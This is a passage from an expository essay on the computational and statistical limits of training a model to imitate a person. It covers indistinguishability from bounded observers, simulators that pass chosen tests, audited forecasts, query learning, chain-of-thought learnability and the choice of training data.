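The further training in the fourth row can matter a lot. Ivanov estimates that among open models with the same base loss, scores on a combined index of capabilities still rise about half as fast as they do at the open frontier. Similarly, hidden reasoning doesn't lower the measured loss, according to overfeed.news, but it can change what a model writes. Even a very capable model can have an infinite loss. Larsen and colleagues give the example of one that never writes the letter Z.

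To check whether the human test can detect a bad imitation, someone might spoil one by replacing one reply in five with a reply from a different person, then run the same blind test. The test also needs many rounds to detect small differences. If people pick the real author 55% of the time, the total variation distance is at least 0.1, but it takes about 780 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting that they are doing better than guessing. At 52.5%, it takes more than 3,000.

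## Choosing a claim that can be supported

If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn to imitate every efficiently samplable source under a strict measure of closeness. A developer can still make a weaker claim. One option is to claim only that no efficient observer can tell the imitator from the person. Another is to keep the strict measure but give the learner better data than a passive record. A third is to limit the claim to a narrower family of sources, such as automata whose states differ enough. How useful each option is depends on the task, because chatting with people, logging in as someone and solving a problem the way that person would make very different demands.

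### Fooling people who don't have the key

For the keyed family D_k in the 1994 proof, an imitator can meet the weaker standard without any training by printing 2n random bits each time. Because f_k is pseudorandom, no efficient observer without the key can tell these strings from real pairs (x, f_k(x)) with x random. Yet the total variation distance between the two distributions is almost 1, and the KL divergence is n bits.

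If the imitator answers at random, an observer who can send challenges might send the same one twice and notice that the answers don't match. To avoid this, the imitator can pick a random key of its own and use it for every answer. It will then fool any efficient observer who has never seen Bob's real answers. But someone who kept a few of those answers can repeat an old challenge, and the imitator will get it wrong unless that challenge and its answer were in its training record. Bob's bank has his real key and will refuse practically every code the imitator gives for a new challenge. So the developer has to state what the observers know, as well as how much computing they can do.

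A next-token predictor without private memory cannot meet even the weaker standard when the text is f(X) followed by X, because any observer can apply f to the predicted X and check that it matches. An imitator that would have to forge Bob's signatures cannot meet it either, because anyone can check them with his public key.

With unlimited computing time, Naor and Rothblum's eavesdropper Eve can fool even Alice, who shares Bob's secret. Eve waits until nearly all the secrets Bob could still have would produce nearly the same next message, and then imitates him. In the worst case, any such Eve must watch at least on the order of 1/δ + s/ε messages, where s is the length of the secret in bits. For a 128-bit secret and ε = 0.01, that is about 12,800 messages, ignoring constant factors. An efficient Eve can't do this for every Bob, so the weaker standard doesn't help with logging in.

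### Passing a chosen set of tests

A developer can also name the tests that the imitator will pass. *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009) proves that such an imitator exists, however complicated the person is. Suppose Bob answers "yes" to each message x with probability g(x), and each test reads a message and an answer and accepts or rejects. For any set of tests and any ε, there is an imitator whose answers every test accepts as often as Bob's, to within ε. If the tests are circuits with at most s gates, the imitator needs s/ε² gates, up to a constant factor.

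One proof builds the simulator by correcting its mistakes.

1. Start with a simulator that answers "yes" half the time, whatever the message.

2. Look for a test that tells the simulator's answers from Bob's with an advantage above ε. If there is none, stop.

3. Raise the probability of "yes" by ε on messages where the test accepts only "yes", and lower it by ε where the test accepts only "no", keeping it between 0 and 1. (If the test was accepting the simulator more often than Bob, do the opposite.) Then go back to step 2.

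Suppose half of Bob's invitations are for weekends, and he says yes to 80% of those and 20% of the weekday ones. One test accepts "yes" for a weekend and "no" for a weekday, so it accepts 80% of Bob's answers and 50% of the simulator's. With ε at 0.05, five corrections bring the simulator to saying yes to 75% of weekend invitations and 25% of weekday ones. The test's advantage is then 0.05, and the process stops.

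Each correction reduces the average squared difference between the simulator's probabilities and Bob's by at least ε². That average starts at no more than 1/4, so there can be at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 100 for an ε of 0.05. The final simulator is a weighted sum of the tests that earlier versions failed. Cao and Vempala used a similar argument to show that minimizing next-token loss produces a model that passes small tests.

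The theorem shows that a simulator exists, but step 2 may be infeasible. A program can try a list of a thousand tests, but the number of circuits with s gates grows exponentially with s. Once s is large enough, these circuits include one that has Bob's key built in and checks whether an answer equals f_k(x). A simulator that fools this circuit has to compute Bob's answers, and finding the circuit amounts to finding the key. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the hardness results.

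If Bob's behaviour is too complicated for any circuit as small as the tests, the simulator may often be wrong about him. The tests can't separate the messages on which the simulator overestimates his chance of saying "yes" from those on which it underestimates it. Even so, Trevisan and colleagues show that when g is always 0 or 1, no predictor as small as the tests has an average error much below half the simulator's.

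They also extend the theorem from answers to whole strings, but only for sources that are nearly random. If no n-bit string is more than 2^k times as likely as it would be under the uniform distribution, the simulator's size is s times a polynomial in 1/ε and 2^k. English carries about 1 bit per letter, compared with 4.7 for random letters, so k is at least about 370 for a reply of 100 letters, which makes the bound useless. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) covers an intermediate case, where the answer has up to a constant multiple of log n bits, which is enough for a single token but not for an email.

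A much simpler way to fool tests that examine only one string is to store genuine samples and replay them at random, an idea that Trevisan and colleagues credit to Elad Verbin. By a standard counting argument, about 900,000 stored strings of 1,000 bits are enough to fool every test with 1,000 gates to within 0.1. A person who wrote 100 replies a day would take about 25 years to produce that many. Such an imitator has learned nothing, and a judge who read 1,100 of its replies would have an even chance of seeing one twice. Tests of this kind should therefore examine many replies at once and compare them with the training record.

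### Forecasts that survive an audit

A test might also look at the model itself. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies such tests for forecasts about individuals, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years. A patient either survives or doesn't, so nobody can check the probability by repeating the event. The tests instead compare real outcomes with outcomes drawn at random using the forecast probabilities.

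Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient program can tell the two groups apart. A forecast of 50% for every patient then passes every efficient test, even though it is wrong about all of them. Dwork and colleagues point out that efficient inspection can therefore fail to reveal an incorrect model.

The table covers four levels of access that a medical board might have when it audits a forecasting program. For each level, it gives a size at which a program that passes is guaranteed to exist, if the board's tests have s gates and a tolerance of ε. In the last row, the size of the tests can grow polynomially with the length d of a patient's description and the length of the program's code.

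| What the board sees | Size that is enough |
|---|---|
| Patients and outcomes | s/ε², up to a constant |
| Patients, outcomes and the forecast for each of those patients | s/ε², up to a constant |
| Forecasts for any patients the board makes up, at most q per test | s·q^(O(1/ε²)) |
| The program's code | d^(2^(O(1/ε²))) |

The size jumps in the third row because the tests can now query the program. Each correction adds a test to the program, and that test contains q copies of the previous version, one for each query. If every test makes two queries and ε is 0.05, 100 corrections multiply the size by at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Dwork and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable if counting groups of mutually connected points in a network is as hard as computer scientists think. A board can use the program's answers to easy problems to check its answers to slightly harder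 ones, and so on, which means the program must solve problems much harder than the board could solve alone.

The first two levels are more practical, and they match conditions that a developer can check. If the board sees only patients and outcomes, the forecasts have to be right on average within every group that the tests can pick out. If the board also sees the forecasts, then about 70% of the patients in each group who have a forecast of 70% must survive. For an imitation of Bob, this means that when the model gives a 70% probability that he will accept a weekend invitation, he accepts about 70% of the time.

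People who chat with an imitator choose what to ask, so they are more like the board in the third row. An imitator that passes tests on logged messages may fail on questions that nobody has asked before.

### Simulators that fool larger tests

The 2009 theorem makes the simulator larger than the tests it fools, which is a problem when the simulator is a next-token model and the tests read whole texts. Suppose such a test can distinguish the model's texts from a person's. At some position, replacing the model's token with the person's must change the test's result noticeably often. To turn this into a test of that one token, we have to let the model write the rest of the text and then apply the original test. The new test contains the model, so it is larger than the model and the theorem doesn't cover it.

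Trevisan and colleagues also proved that, in general, simulators can't be much smaller than the tests. For every size s, there is a function that a test only polynomially larger in n can tell apart from any simulator with s gates, with an advantage of 0.45.

*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) gets around this limit by choosing the simulator's size after fixing the function. The 2009 counterexample depends on fixing the size first and then choosing a function slightly too complex for a simulator of that size. For any function g, any power k and any ε, there is some size s such that a simulator with s gates fools every test with up to s^k gates, to within ε.

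The proof repeats the correction method, using larger tests as the simulator grows. If a test of size s^k detects a simulator of size s, the method adds that test to the simulator, which grows to roughly size s^k. Each addition reduces the squared error by about ε², so there can be only about 1/ε² additions. The simulator therefore reaches a size s at which no test up to the much larger size s^k detects it.

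However, the size can be enormous. With k at 100 and ε at 0.1, the paper's bound is n to the power 10³⁰⁰. The error per token would have to be about 0.001 to limit the advantage to 0.1 over a text of 100 tokens, which allows a million rounds of growth instead of 100. At any practical length, the bound is far larger than a complete table of answers, so the result doesn't give a practical next-token predictor for sources such as f(X) followed by X.

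Dwork and Tankala's follow-up, *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), uses these simulators to work out what a judge with limited computing power can learn from a fixed number of labelled examples of a yes-or-no function on random inputs. Such a judge can essentially check only how often the answer is "yes" within each of a fixed number of groups, where a small program assigns inputs to groups. So when a judge reads a few dozen of an imitator's answers, the verdict depends only on averages of this kind.

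### When the critics find nothing

*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that the generator in a generative adversarial network may not have learned the distribution even when the classifier it trains against, called the critic, can't distinguish its samples from real data.

If there is a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits, then for many natural continuous distributions, a small neural network can turn random noise into samples that no polynomial-size critic can distinguish from real ones, provided the critic's output changes only gradually with its input. Yet the samples are far from the target in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved on average to turn one distribution into the other. Better optimization wouldn't help, because the network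 already achieves the best possible value of the training objective.

An undetected difference between Bob and his imitation may not matter for a synthetic voice that only has to sound right to listeners. It matters if someone uses the samples to estimate how often Bob does something, or if stronger tests appear later. For example, a newly trained model can reveal flaws in an older one, and a leaked key would let anyone check old codes. A claim that no current critic can tell the imitation from Bob should therefore include the date it was made.

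### Asking the person questions

Noisy parity becomes easy to learn if the learner can choose the inputs. Apart from the noise, an input with a single 1, at position 5, has label 1 exactly when the secret set S contains position 5. With 1,000 positions and 10% noise, the learner can query each position 21 times, for 21,000 queries in total, and take the majority label for each position. This finds all of S with a probability of more than 99.8%.

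A person who remembers an earlier answer may repeat the same mistake when asked again. The learner can instead ask about 45 random inputs and every version of each with one bit flipped. For each bit, comparing the answers and taking a majority over the 45 inputs finds all of S with probability above 99%. This takes about 45,000 questions, or 125 hours at ten seconds each.

Questions help with a parity because flipping one bit of the input either always changes the true label or never does. If flipping a bit had any such regular effect on a pseudorandom function, an efficient program could use it to tell the function from a random one. A pseudorandom function must look random even to efficient programs that choose their inputs, so questioning Bob's bank card doesn't help a learner predict the next code.

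Other sources fall between these two. For example, a learner that chooses its questions may be able to break a weak pseudorandom function. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can identify any deterministic finite automaton if it can ask whether particular strings are accepted and gets a counterexample whenever it guesses the wrong automaton. Without such questions, learning these automata is as hard as breaking RSA.

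This is a reason to use interviews that change one circumstance at a time when building an imitation of a person. An interviewer could ask whether Bob would take the job, then ask again with a longer commute and everything else the same. If Bob follows the same rule in hypothetical cases as in real ones, his answers reveal that rule.

### Recording the steps

A learner can also do better if the record shows how the person reached each answer. If the automaton that keeps track of a parity recorded after each bit whether the count so far was even or odd, the record would change exactly when a 1 appeared at a position in S. Twenty random strings of 1,000 bits would then almost certainly reveal the whole set.

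Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) proved a general result of this kind in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. In their setting, a fixed rule reads the text so far and writes the next token, and the token written after T steps is the answer. In their main example, the rule computes a weighted sum of the last d bits, adds a constant b, and writes 1 if the total is at least zero.

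For example, suppose the rule writes 1 only if the last two bits were both 0. Starting from 00, it writes 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. If w₁ is the weight of the latest bit and w₂ the weight of the one before, the first three steps show that b ≥ 0, w₁ + b < 0 and w₂ + b < 0. Each recorded step gives one such inequality, and linear programming quickly finds weights that satisfy them all. Someone who saw only the sixth bit, 0, would not have these inequalities.

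Without the steps, no efficient learner can predict the answers even slightly better than chance, assuming that certain shallow circuits are hard to learn. That assumption follows from either the security of RSA or the hardness of a lattice problem, so it could still hold if RSA were broken. The obstacle is computation, since a number of examples proportional to d² is enough with or without the steps.

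Recorded intermediate steps can even let an attacker break a cipher. Suppose Bob's bank card leaked the 128-bit value it held just before the last round of AES. An attacker could apply that round's public scrambling, compare the result with the output to get the round's key, and compute the full 128-bit key from it. In 1999 Paul Kocher and colleagues recovered keys from smart cards by measuring their power use while computing. Card makers now try to prevent such leaks, so an ordinary record of Bob's codes won't contain these steps.

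The guarantee assumes that all the steps come from one method. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) showed that two methods are enough to make learning hard again, even if they always give the same answers. In its first result, each problem goes to one of two "thinkers", and the training record shows which one solved it. The learner can copy each thinker on the kind of problem that thinker usually gets. But it can't efficiently work out which thinker would have received a new problem, so it doesn't know which copy to trust. The proof assumes either that certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers or that simple pseudorandom generators exist.

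The learner can still produce two worked solutions, one of which is very likely right. A small set of examples from a single thinker can also be enough, even when a much larger unsorted mixture isn't. If the learner can choose which thinker to ask as it goes along, it can again learn efficiently, and the number of requests it makes to each thinker doesn't depend on the target accuracy.

A single person may behave like several thinkers. Bob might price a job from memory for an old client and with a spreadsheet for a new one. His written steps may also differ from the ones he used, because people often work something out in their heads and then write a tidier version. The 2025 theorem doesn't cover such a record because it requires each step to follow from the visible text before it.

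Testing whether an imitator reasons as Bob does, and not just whether it reaches his answers, requires a stricter measure of success. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) counts an output as a failure if even one token of its reasoning differs from the recorded reasoning. An imitator that gets each token right 99.9% of the time would reproduce a 500-token chain only about 61% of the time.

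### Training on the most informative occasions

Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proved in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* that, if one-way functions exist, efficient learners don't always do best when trained on examples that resemble the cases they will face.

In the proof, each function computes hard-to-predict bits from an n-bit key, except on n special inputs, where it returns the bits of the key. A learner trained on random inputs will practically never see a special one. When n is 128, the chance is less than one in 10³⁶ per example. A learner trained only on random special inputs needs about 700 examples to see them all, and can then compute the function everywhere. Pérez-Guijarro concedes that the example is artificial and asks whether there are more natural ones.

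Noisy parity is an example. Suppose S contains 500 of 1,000 positions, the noise is 10%, and each input bit is 1 with probability one in a thousand instead of one half, so most inputs contain very few 1s. When position 5 holds a 1, the label is 1 about 65% of the time if S contains that position, and about 35% of the time if it doesn't. About 300,000 such examples are enough to find S by counting, and a learner that knows S can predict the labels of ordinary random inputs.

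In a person's record, the special inputs correspond to the few places where the person states a rule outright, such as in a handover note to a colleague. Inputs with few 1s correspond to days when only one or two things were unusual. A developer who picks examples at random from ten years of email gives such passages very little weight. But if Bob never states or reveals his rule, changing the training mixture won't help.

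### Matching the claim to the job

The table compares these options for an efficient imitator. "Close imitation" means a small total variation distance from the person.

| Claim | Chatting with people | Logging in as the person | Solving a problem as they would |
|---|---|---|---|
| No efficient stranger can tell the two apart | Enough, unless someone has old answers to compare | Useless, because the bank has the key | Weak, because a wrong answer can look right |
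| The imitator passes a published list of tests | Enough if the tests cover what listeners notice | Useless for keyed codes | Enough if the tests check the solutions |
| Close imitation, after chosen questions | More than enough | Possible for noisy parity, but not for ciphers | Suits rules that respond simply to each change |
| Close imitation, after recorded steps | More than enough | Possible only if the steps that use the key leak | Suits people who write down one consistent method |
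| Close imitation, after training on informative occasions | More than enough | Possible only if the record gives away the key | Suits people who have stated their rules somewhere |

A developer can support the claim about a published list of tests with a modest amount of data. Suppose the list has 5,000 tests, chosen before anyone looks at the held-back replies. With about 17,000 of Bob's replies, the developer can estimate how often each test accepts them to within 0.02, for all the tests at once, with 99% confidence. Bob would write that many replies in about six months at 100 a day. A list of a million tests needs only about 24,000 replies. These figures are for independent replies, which real replies aren't, so the developer should hold back more.

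A claim about short passages is also easier to satisfy than one about whole texts. Cao and Vempala show that any test that reads a genuine history and the next k tokens has an advantage of at most √(kε/2), where ε is the excess loss per token in nats. For passages of ten tokens and an advantage of 0.05, the excess loss can be as high as 0.0007 bits per token, a hundred times the limit for a text of a thousand tokens. The developer still can't measure the excess directly. The bound also applies only after a genuine history, so it is better suited to a program that suggests the next few words of Bob's email than to one that carries on the correspondence alone.
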